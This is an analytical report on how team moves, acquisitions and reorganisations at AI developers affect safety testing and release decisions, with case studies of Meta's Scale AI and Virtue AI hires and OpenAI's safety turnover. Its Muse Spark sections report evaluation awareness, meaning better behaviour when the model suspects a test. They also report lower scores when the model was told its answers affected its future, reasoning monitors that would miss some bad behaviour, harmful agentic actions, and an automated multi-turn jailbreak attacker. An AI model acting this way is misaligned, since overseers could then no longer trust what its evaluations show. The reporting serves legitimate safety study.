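# How team moves and acquisitions affect safety evaluation at AI developers

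## What safety evaluation involves and what changes when a team moves

Safety evaluation at an artificial intelligence (AI) developer means testing a model for dangerous abilities and harmful tendencies, and testing how strong its safeguards are, to help decide whether and how to release it. Most of the testers work for the company that built the model. This section examines what happens to their work when a team leaves for a competitor, when another company buys their employer, or when management reorganizes the team or replaces its testing software.

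People now move quickly between AI developers. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Google lost two researchers in a single week of June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who worked on the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Neither is a safety tester, but testers work in the same job market.

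Releases have sped up as well. In *The Release Clock*, the commentator Segreto counted 8 flagship models from seven developers in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. Spread evenly, the 2026 figure is about one flagship from each developer every eight weeks. This is one person's count and depends heavily on what qualifies as a flagship, but developers' own documents also suggest a fast pace. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the report that accompanied those models, on June 9, followed by cards for Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Outsiders can delay a wider release. OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the US government wanted time to assess it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*.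 Still, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes technical progress as faster than many of the frameworks meant to evaluate and govern it.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking testing to release. It sets risk thresholds and the steps required when a model reaches them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. More than a dozen developers have followed, according to a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

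Most frameworks use two thresholds in sequence. The first is whether the model, without extra safeguards, could enable extreme harm, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. If it could, the developer must then judge whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough to release the model or continue training it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. It is appealing because a company commits itself before it knows which model will trigger the commitment. Deciding exactly where to draw the line is harder, as the Forum acknowledges for computer attacks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

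Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policies keep changing, so testers can face new rules without changing employer. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It released a substantially rewritten version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8.

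### One evaluation, from threat to report

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives enough detail to follow one test, the Virology Capabilities Test, most of the way through. The test is a set of multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the general practice around it. What testers don't write down mostly has to be inferred from the nature of the work.

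Safety evaluation starts with a description of a threat. Anthropic, for example, worries that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Developers usually work out these descriptions with outside experts, through workshops, surveys and tabletop exercises. They then break the threat into parts. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) divides it by the tasks an attacker would give the model, the abilities the attacker would exploit and the other tools involved. Developers write down the chosen scenario, but the scenarios the experts discussed and rejected, and their reasons, are more likely to be remembered only by the people who took part.

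Next, someone builds tasks that stand in for the threat. Two non-profit organisations, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, wrote the virology test. Experts who took it averaged 0.221, and Anthropic uses that score as its threshold for notable ability. A task can look sound and still measure the wrong thing. In another Anthropic test, the model designs DNA fragments meant to slip past the screening that gene-synthesis companies perform. Anthropic plans to retire this test because the automatic scoring may reject valid designs and pass others that would never yield a working virus. It recorded that reason. Without that record, a successor who inherited the code would have seen a test that appeared to work and had no reason to distrust its scores.

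A test harness, the software that gives the model its questions, tools and time limits and scores its answers, then runs the tasks. The code and settings stay on a server when people leave, but knowledge of how they affect a score may be lost. Anthropic recently updated the software behind the virology test to handle newer models' reasoning settings. The effect on scores is visible only because somebody ran both versions on the same models. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 in the old version to 0.55 in the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right, since both models score far above the experts' average.

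Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training, probably depends on personal skill more than any other step. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a test score doesn't show whether a model refused or lacked the knowledge. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores from a "helpful-only" version without those safeguards, and found that even this version sometimes refused or underperformed. The tester has to work out whether a low score comes from a poor prompt, a broken tool, a refusal or a real limit. The Forum recommends working closely with the engineers who carry out the last stages of training, but a company can't store those working relationships in a code repository. Anthropic calls drawing full scientific help from a model "challenging and error-prone", even for experienced researchers.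 A methods file can list the prompts that worked, but it will seldom include the failed ones, which would save the next tester the most time.

The developer then has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, because no formula turns the scores into a verdict. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test. On two longer virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just over the mark of 0.80, but on the DNA test it met every criterion for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold and applies the safeguards as if it had. Human ratings are even more open to interpretation. Two chemistry experts found the model's help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero.

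For another risk, that AI could take over AI research itself, Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. The main evidence that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace Anthropic's researchers is now that they have used it in their daily work and do not think it is close to doing so. Anthropic does write up examples of where the model fell short, but if its senior researchers left, it would lose much of what it compares the model against.

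According to the Forum, most developers keep testers separate from the teams that build models, and some also keep them separate from the people who make the final decision, so that project pressure does not fall directly on the testers. Those decision-makers typically have go/no-go authority, and they formally accept any remaining risk. Tests of a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks, which gives a newcomer little time to learn whom to call. A new tester may find the decision-maker named in a policy, but not how unusual a result must be before a late-night call is welcome, or what happened to the last person who made one.

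Finally, the developer publishes a report. Two days after issuing its June system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a list of corrections for errors that included charts with the wrong model name and a best result credited to the wrong effort setting. Later readers can use such a list to see which results were wrong, but few organisations keep one for their internal drafts. Outside assessors may also hold part of the record, since they can check the tests of both ability and safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) explains. Other evidence stays inside the company. For example, Anthropic cut many of its measures of how much AI speeds up its own research from the public version of its August 2026 risk report.

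### What a change can damage

Institutional memory is what an organisation knows from past work, held in people, documents, tools and routines. Outsiders can look for it in how a developer explains dropping or changing a test. Giving a reason, or reporting old and new scores side by side as in the virology case, suggests that the memory is intact. Dropping a test from one report to the next without explanation may mean the memory has been lost, although secrecy could also explain the omission.

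Escalation norms are the written and unwritten rules on who hears of a worrying result, how fast, and who may stop a release. Developers publish some of the written rules. On April 29, 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Tracing a concern can reveal the unwritten rules, by showing whether a person with authority received it before release and answered it, or whether it first surfaced in a resignation letter or the press.

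Evaluation rigour is how well a test would detect the risk it targets, and how far others can repeat and check its result. The best evidence of rigour comes from repeating the same test on the same model, either before and after the move or acquisition or with an outside party running it. If nobody has repeated the test, the remaining evidence is how the developer ran it, such as the number of days allowed for testing, the human baseline, the error margins and the work put into eliciting the model's capabilities.

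A team may bring its memory and skill to a new employer but have no access to the executives there. Change can also help, since a newcomer may be the first to ask why a weak test is still in use.

### Five kinds of change

In a full acquisition, the buyer takes the whole company, including its staff, documents, code and contracts, so formally nothing is lost. But the acquired firm's leaders report to someone else from then on, and employees can still leave. SpaceX's takeover of xAI is an example. Hiscott and colleagues now list xAI's Grok models under the name SpaceXAI.

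In a licence-and-hire deal, a company hires a firm's leaders and staff and licenses its technology or takes a stake, without buying the whole firm. Goldman (2025) explained in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that by mid-2025 this had become a standard way for large technology companies to obtain know-how from start-ups, partly because competition regulators find it harder to block. Microsoft had used it with Inflection and Amazon with Adept, and Meta was in talks with the data company Scale AI. The old firm keeps its remaining staff, its customers' contracts and any records the licence does not cover, so people and files can end up in different companies. The people hired may also move again, as Shazeer did when he left for OpenAI in 2026 after Google had rehired him through such a deal with Character.AI.

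In a team move, several people who worked together leave one organisation and join another at about the same time. Their documents, code and contracts stay behind, and duties of confidentiality limit what they may rebuild from memory. The team therefore works at the new employer without its notes, which nobody still at the former employer can fully interpret. Goldman relays a former Meta engineer's account of a move like this, in which several developers of PyTorch, the software beneath most large language models, went to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

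An internal reorganisation changes reporting lines but leaves people, documents, code and contracts in place. Meta reorganised its generative AI teams several times in the two years before Goldman wrote, and OpenAI has rearranged its safety staff more than once. The main risk is to escalation, because a tester's usual contact may still be reachable but no longer have a say over the release.

Last, a developer may keep the same staff and managers but rebuild its technical stack, meaning the infrastructure, training code, data pipelines and testing software it uses to build and test models. Anthropic's update to the virology test was a very small case of this. A larger rebuild could undermine comparisons with older models, which much testing relies on. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often clear a new model by showing that it is no more capable than an older one already judged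 safe. That argument holds only if both models were given the same test under the same conditions.

Real cases combine these kinds. After acquiring a company, a buyer will often reorganise it and then move it onto the buyer's systems, and by that point it is hard to say which step harmed safety evaluation.

### Separating a merger's effect from everything else

Researchers who study mergers in other industries face the same difficulty. Many handle it with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change at organisations that merged with the change over the same period at similar ones that did not.

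Suppose that a group of hospitals recorded 20 serious errors per 10,000 patients in the year before they merged and 26 in the year after. The merger seems to have added 6. But suppose that similar hospitals which stayed independent went from 18 to 22 over the same years, a rise of 4 that no merger can explain. The estimate is then

(26 − 20) − (22 − 18) = 2

extra errors per 10,000 patients, a third of what the simple before-and-after comparison suggested.

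The result is reliable only if the merging hospitals would have followed the same trend as the others without the merger. Researchers can't observe that trend, so they check whether the two groups moved in parallel in the years before. The assumption fails if hospitals merge because they are already getting worse, and researchers would then wrongly attribute the earlier decline to the merger. The result can also be misleading if the new owner introduces stricter reporting, because recorded errors then rise even if actual errors don't.

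Researchers cannot yet make this kind of comparison among AI developers. There are few developers, they rarely publish the same safety measure before and after a change, and so many are gaining and losing staff at once that it would be hard to find an unaffected control group.

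## Teams that joined Meta from Scale AI and Virtue AI

There is no control group for studying how team moves affect safety evaluation, so the evidence has to come from case histories. Meta provides two, because it hired safety specialists from outside twice in about a year. In mid-2025 it brought in the founder of the data company Scale AI, who now approves Meta's model releases, and then the head of Scale's evaluation lab. In June 2026 it hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that sold security testing for AI systems, but that group lasted only about three months.

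### The Scale AI deal

Scale AI prepared training data for most of the leading developers. In June 2025, after talks that Goldman described while they were under way, Meta took a stake in Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. He became Meta's first Chief AI Officer and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to *Alexandr Wang*, a profile on Meta's website. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg announced the lab on June 30 and put all of Meta's AI businesses and projects under it.

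Scale also had a group that tested other companies' models, the Safety, Evaluations and Analysis Lab, or SEAL. Summer Yue founded it after leaving Google for Scale in November 2023. Yue launched its leaderboard in May 2024, which ranks language models on questions kept private so that developers cannot train on them, and moved to Meta in July 2025 to work on safety and alignment. These dates come from IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia and a weak source. TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025) confirms the move but gets Yue's name wrong. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is better evidence, since it describes how the company tested its 2026 model and lists Yue as the contact.

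It is harder to tell how many colleagues came too. TBPN Digest expected other Scale researchers to follow, but Meta credits the Muse Spark report to teams, not individuals. In *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, Jackson (2025) also counted seven researchers from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the hardware company Sesame among the lab's recruits. Any of them could have brought testing habits from their previous employers.

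Scale went on testing models after Yue, the founder of its evaluation lab, left. It ran two of its own tests on Muse Spark, and it publishes results for one of them, FORTRESS, on a leaderboard at its Scale Labs site. So Scale had kept the private questions and enough people to use them. It is less clear how many of the original staff remain, or whether they still work under the name SEAL.

Keeping the questions at Scale also protects them. If Yue had taken them to Meta, Meta could have trained on them, and the leaderboard would have become useless for judging Meta's models. However, Meta owns part of Scale, and the executive who approves Meta's releases founded Scale. Scale's FORTRESS result therefore deserves less trust than the same result from a firm without those ties, although Meta lists FORTRESS under third-party testing and describes Scale's evaluation as independent.

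Still, Scale does not seem to have favored Meta, its investor. FORTRESS measures how much a model helps with extremely harmful requests, so lower scores are safer. Muse Spark scored 20.3, worse than GPT-5.4 Pro (14.8) and Claude Opus 4.6 (13.0) but better than Gemini 3.1 Pro (29.8). Meta AI, the product built on Muse Spark, scored 24.0, worse than the model alone, despite its extra safeguards.

Muse Spark also did poorly on Scale's other test, PropensityBench. The test places a model as an agent in 979 scenarios, each with a safe tool and a dangerous one that would work equally well, and then applies pressure in 12 escalating messages. Muse Spark acted harmfully in 24.5% of cases. This was a lower rate than the older GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but Scale had not run the test on the newer models Meta used for comparison. Muse Spark's stated plans matched its actions only 55% of the time, and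 a monitor reading its reasoning would have missed a quarter of the bad behaviour.

### How Meta's release rules changed

Meta published its first safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025, four months before Wang arrived. In 2026, Meta replaced it with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Like Anthropic's tests, both versions start from descriptions of threats, which Meta calls threat scenarios.

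| | February 2025 | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| General basis for the thresholds | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | The model would "substantially contribute" to one |
| A model at the critical threshold | Stop development if safeguards cannot reduce the risk | "Develop with Mitigations" |
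| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |

The new threshold wording, "substantially contribute", is stricter than "uniquely enable". Under "uniquely enable", a developer can discount any help that a rival's model would also give, so the rule covers less as rivals catch up. The new wording doesn't allow that. But the practical difference is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 version already used a looser phrase, "significant uplift", for its middle threshold, and version 2 keeps "uniquely enable" in one of the two routes to the critical threshold. Meta also still limits the framework to outcomes that nobody could bring about today without general-purpose AI.

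Meta's rules for models that reach the critical threshold have become weaker. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the risk. Now it says it will continue only if its risk assessments are complete and safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". The two rules might lead to the same decision in a clear-cut case, but the newer one leaves more room to continue development while people argue about whether the safeguards are good enough.

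Adding loss of control strengthens the framework, and some of the new scenarios directly concern testing. In one, AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than the organisation can evaluate them. In another, models behave differently under test than in use.

Meta also promises to publish a "preparedness report" with each frontier release. The report is meant to cover the test results, the effort put into drawing out the model's abilities, the time and resources spent, and the access testers had. Outsiders need these details to judge how rigorous the testing was. However, Meta has no fixed set of tests, so it could drop one between models without breaking its own rules. It also presumes that a model with "non-material" changes keeps the original's risk rating, and Meta decides which changes are material.

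### Two officers and the power to release

Meta's clauses on who approves a release are not quite consistent: one lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve a model, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Under either clause, Wang, as Chief AI Officer, can release a model over the Director's objection. The Director has more influence earlier, when the two officers jointly assign the model's risk level before safeguards, which determines what protection it needs.

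Meta does not name the Director where it describes the role. Yue is the most likely holder, as the contact for the Muse Spark report and, according to IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue*, a director at the lab, but neither fact confirms this. If Yue is the Director, both officers came from Scale, where Wang was chief executive and Yue was vice president of research.

There is a reasonable case for giving two people this much authority. Outsiders could not tell who sat on the "leadership team" of 2025, and when a group decides, each member can assume that somebody else has read the test results. A tester with a worrying score now knows whom to tell. If Yue is the Director, one of the two has run an evaluation lab and can probably tell a real warning from a broken test. The two would also have worked together before joining Meta, so they could discuss a concern by phone instead of going through a committee.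 The framework also requires the Chief AI Officer to give the Director enough staff, money and computing power to do the job.

The case against this arrangement looks stronger in principle. Wang, who approves releases, also runs the lab that builds the models and so has the most to gain from releasing them. The Frontier Model Forum found that most developers separate testers from builders, but at Meta both groups ultimately report to Wang. A long working relationship could also make it harder for the Director to object to Wang, especially because Wang controls the Director's budget.

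Meta is developing a procedure for staff to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish and with protection from retaliation. Staff would no longer have to guess whom to tell. But every report ultimately goes to Meta's internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, and the clause makes no exception for reports about one of the recipients. An employee who thought Wang had released a model too early would be complaining to Wang, among others. The handling of such a complaint therefore depends largely on the governance function, which also reviews risk management periodically, and on the board, which oversees compliance. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether either would overrule Wang.

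### The Muse Spark report

Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and published a post on its testing the same day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The full safety report, more than 150 pages long, is dated April 28. Meta requires publication only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and 20 days may well satisfy that. But during those 20 days, people were using the model while outsiders could not fully check its safety case.

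Meta names the Chief AI Officer and the Director as the key decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk level. They concluded that the model without safeguards probably reached "high risk" for chemical and biological threats. Muse Spark scored 49.7%, more than twice the experts' average, on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic also uses.

In addition to exam questions, Meta used 44 tasks that it built with the consultancy Faculty around the obstacles that would normally stop an attacker. Muse Spark earned at least half the available points on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, 8 of the 16 biological tasks and 12 of the 13 operational tasks, such as planning and avoiding detection. The model had no outside tools, so Meta treats these scores as a lower bound. Experts often disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attack, and Meta left the measure of such mistakes out of the published results.

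Meta then added safeguards and judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". Meta AI refused 98.0% of a set of biological requests that a model should refuse, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 74.7% for GPT-5.4. Meta withheld some details of its safeguards to avoid weakening them. It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help a well-resourced group develop a new kind of biological weapon, arguing that this mattered less while people could use the model only through Meta's own products.

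The "high risk" finding suggests that the officers will record an inconvenient result. It does not show what they would do if the safeguards fell short, since in this case Meta had to add protections but could still launch. Kanchwala's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'* reported in September 2026 that Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed the rollout of Muse for additional checks. This hints at stronger evidence, since a delay holds back a product and is therefore better evidence than a policy. A record of who asked for the delay and what the checks found would make it stronger still.

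### A model that recognised its tests

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, found more evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested, and testers usually look for it in the model's written reasoning. Muse Spark's reasoning mentioned Apollo by name and sometimes gave the test as the reason for behaving well. Apollo pointed out that this makes good results hard to interpret, because the model might behave differently with real users.

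Meta followed up with its own tests. In its summary, Meta reports that Muse Spark suspected it was being tested in 19.8% of samples on public tests and 2.0% on internal ones, but the detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%. The lower pair is probably right, because the rates Meta lists for the six public tests average 17.6%. Either way, the gap is large, possibly because the training data included discussions of the public tests or because Meta's internal scenarios are more realistic.

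Meta then checked whether suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour by comparing runs in which the reasoning mentioned a test with other runs of the same evaluation. It found a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations. (Elsewhere it counts 3 of 10, perhaps leaving out those in which the model showed no suspicion.) All three are public, and the model did better on each when it suspected a test. For example, when a question referred to a missing image, the model made up an answer in 14% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 32% of the others. The model suspected a test in only a small minority of runs on these three evaluations, so those runs raised the overall scores only slightly.

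In its release decision, Meta relied on suspicion being rare in its chemical and biological tests, where it appeared in at most 2.1% of samples. This is only partly reassuring because, as Meta acknowledges, a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down, and reading its reasoning would not reveal that.

### Comparison with Llama 4

A year earlier, Meta had published far less. Its model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, covered chemical and biological weapons testing in a short passage without scores. The launch is better known for a dispute over ordinary benchmarks. According to VentureBeat, critics accused Meta of using unreleased, specially optimised versions of the model to improve its public standing, which Meta denied, while insiders blamed a rushed schedule and bugs.

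The Muse Spark report fills in part of the missing record because Meta ran some of its biology tests on Llama 4 Maverick for comparison. That model scored 26.1% on the virology test, already a little above the experts' average. The score doesn't prove that Llama 4 was dangerous, but anyone could download the model, and the public could have judged it better if the score had come out with the release.

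Several things besides the arrival of people from Scale could explain the improvement, although the timing fits their influence. Legislators had turned voluntary frameworks into legal duties, and Meta itself ties some of its reporting to "evolving regulatory requirements". Muse Spark is also a much stronger model, and a score of 49.7% needs a fuller explanation than one of 26.1%. Meta had rebuilt its technical stack and hired from several rivals in the same months. The vocabulary may also have come from elsewhere, since OpenAI has a "Preparedness Framework" and Anthropic a "Responsible Scaling Policy".

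### Which tests came from Scale

Tests offer a rough measure of how much a team brings with it, because they are easier to trace than habits. Besides the two tests that Scale ran itself, Meta used several public ones that Scale staff had helped write with the Center for AI Safety. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons. MASK checks whether a model lies under pressure. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, which Meta used to see whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

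Of these, WMDP was the most relevant to the "high risk" finding, but Meta learned very little from it. Muse Spark scored 88.4% on the biology questions and Llama 4 Maverick scored 85.9%, although their virology scores differed widely. Meta considers WMDP largely saturated, meaning that most leading models score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. SecureBio's tests, including the one on virology, and the tasks built with Faculty were more informative.

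WMDP scores can also depend on what a model is told about the consequences of its answers. In one experiment, Meta told Muse Spark that its answers could affect its future, with warnings as severe as being shut down if it knew too much. Its scores fell significantly on two of six chemical and biological data sets, both of them parts of WMDP. The average drop was only about 4 percentage points, far too small to hide the model's knowledge. Even so, a team that brings a familiar test to a new employer may be using one that models have learned to recognise.

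Meta gave more weight to MASK, using it alongside a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents to judge the risk of losing control of the model. Muse Spark gave honest answers 89.1% of the time on MASK, but on the other test it took harmful actions in 47.7% of scenarios, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta accepted the second result because Meta AI did not yet let the model act as an agent in that way. If that changes, the release decision will need to be reconsidered.

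An automated attacker that Meta built to break its own safeguards may be the best sign of inherited skill. The attacker talks to a model over several turns and adapts when an attempt fails. Meta based it on work by Kritz and colleagues, who were at Scale when they published the method in 2025. Used after several simpler attacks, it brought the share of harmful requests that got through to 44.6% for Muse Spark and 63% for Meta AI.

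That was surprising because the product has more safeguards than the bare model. Meta's testers traced most of the gap to the product's standing instructions, which pushed the model to be more accommodating. They rewrote the instructions before launch, which lowered the rate to 52%, and published the problems that remained. This was rigorous work, and a less experienced team might have missed the gap by testing only the bare model.

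It is unclear whether that experience came from Scale. The attack method, WMDP and MASK are all public, so Meta could have used them without hiring anyone. Scale kept its own tests, which have private questions. Yue and any colleagues could mostly bring judgement about which tests to trust and where to look for problems, which a list of benchmarks cannot measure.

### The Virtue AI team

Virtue AI sold software that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, blocks unsafe behaviour while they run and helps companies manage their use. Axios reported on June 25, 2026, in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, that Meta was hiring three of Virtue AI's founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and other members of the team. Axios presented this as another case of hiring a team instead of buying a company, as when Meta hired the team behind the start-up Dreamer in March. The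 terms remained undisclosed, so it is unclear whether Meta also licensed Virtue AI's software.

The founders seem to have thought hard about the move. *为什么是 Virtue AI？* ("Why Virtue AI?"), a Chinese article published in July (郑, 2026), describes long discussions between Li and the team before they decided, and quotes a remark that Meta was not the only company interested in buying them. The article predates the break, so it doesn't explain why they left.

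Meta split up the founders. According to Axios, Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who heads FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab. Song became vice president of AI research. Hale (2026) reported in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* that Song was soon talking about "economically valuable" AI agents. None of the three was reported to answer to the Director of Alignment and Risk. They may still have worked with the testers, but Meta had not obviously put them in positions to hold up a release.

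Ninety-nine days after the Axios story, on October 2, Meta confirmed that it was letting the Virtue AI hires go. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, attributed this to clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). Stone added that the lab was still focused on safety, alignment and the risks of the most advanced models.

The phrase "work styles" in Meta's statement could mean many things. The three prominent academics may have found a product company too hurried, or their managers may have found them too slow. They may also have disagreed about safety. Nothing in Meta's statement suggests this, but employers rarely explain departures fully. Meta lost little beyond time and money unless the team had started building tests, in which case it now has tools whose developers left after a few months, probably before anyone else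 had learned the tools' quirks.

Other organisations may also have lost out when Virtue AI's team joined Meta. Gold notes that Virtue AI had previously worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. An outside tester can compare several developers' models, but that knowledge becomes much harder to use once the tester works for one of those developers. Meta let the team go three months later, but that does not restore the old arrangement, especially if clients have already found another supplier.

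The two groups joined Meta in very different positions. Wang started at the top and could shape the rules, and Yue joined an organisation run by a former boss. Virtue AI's founders reported to two different managers in a lab that already had its own safety team and framework. It seems plausible that a team's way of working survives better when its members stay together and have a decision-maker who knows them. But Meta also invested far more money in the Scale deal, and personal fit may explain the rest of the difference. Two cases at one company are too few to separate these explanations or to show how often such hires fail.

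## Reorganisation and change of ownership at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI has mostly rearranged its existing staff, whereas Meta hired its safety specialists from outside. Between May 2024 and August 2026, OpenAI closed three teams with a safety or mission role, replaced its head of preparedness (its name for work on catastrophic risks) more than once, and put its safety staff under a research executive. From April 2025 it used a single published procedure for deciding whether a model is safe to release, so one can ask whether that procedure still worked after the staff changes.

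### From a test score to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" would significantly add to existing ways of causing severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" would open up a new way of causing severe harm, and needs safeguards during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

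Evaluators begin with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. The evaluators use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, and still treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. The scores, and anything odd about them, go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study run by outsiders.

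If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out how harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster".

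The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release by itself until safety concerns were resolved. The framework, published two months later, gives the power to reverse decisions to the board as a whole.

A tester with a worrying result therefore knows where to take it first. Urgent cases have a fast track, and employees can report breaches of the framework. They can also ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, which lets a tester find out whether a warning got through. The main weakness is that leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can overrule them.

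Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew, and the role of chair is meant to rotate. A spokesperson said in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that OpenAI wanted this arrangement to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". Rotation is sensible to a point, since a new chair may question a test that everyone else has stopped thinking about. But at the 2026 pace of about one flagship model every eight weeks, a chair would see only six or seven releases in a one-year term. The group's written decisions and reasoning would help a successor, though probably less than having a former chair nearby to ask.

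Sandhini Agarwal was chairing the group by April 2025 and, according to the spokesperson, was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Agarwal left the company in July 2026. The framework does not list the group's members, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether Agarwal was still chair at the time or the role had already rotated to someone else.

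OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, gave a named Preparedness team the job of running evaluations and holding safety drills. The 2025 version refers only to a "safety organization leader" and gives drills a lower priority, in favour of continuous attacks on the company's own safeguards. Because it doesn't name a team, the procedure survives a reorganisation on paper. But unlike those attacks, drills also show newcomers whom to call, and a company that keeps changing its managers needs that practice more than most.

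### Teams closed and leaders replaced

Most of the dates for what happened to the people involved in this procedure come from Obsolete and from The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

| Date | Change | Where the people went |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment, a team formed in 2023 to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely | Co-leads Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave; Leike joins Anthropic |
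| July 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaces Aleksander Mądry as head of preparedness | Mądry moves to AI reasoning |
| August 2024 | Co-founder John Schulman, who led alignment work, leaves | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 |
| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands AGI Readiness | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, head of safety systems, leaves | Later joins Thinking Machines Lab |
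| About March 2025 | Candela steps down | Becomes an "intern" on an OpenAI health-care team |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment and hires Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness | Joshua Achiam becomes "chief futurist"; Scandinaro comes from Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Safety teams move under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, leaves, as do Achiam and Agarwal |
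| By mid-August 2026 | Scandinaro no longer heads preparedness | Stays, to work on AI that improves itself |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports, resigns | |

The changes in who led preparedness and safety systems were the closest to OpenAI's safety tests. Superalignment did long-term research, and the closure of Mission Alignment probably had very little effect on the evaluators. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes Mission Alignment as seven people whose job was to promote the company's mission, all of whom moved to other teams, though Gizmodo and The Next Web treat it as the successor to Superalignment.

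The preparedness job has had particularly high turnover. Candela and Scandinaro each held it for less than a year, which is shorter than one term on the Safety Advisory Group. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising the job in December 2025 at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. The duties included building threat models, running evaluations and setting risk thresholds, which make up most of the evaluation process.

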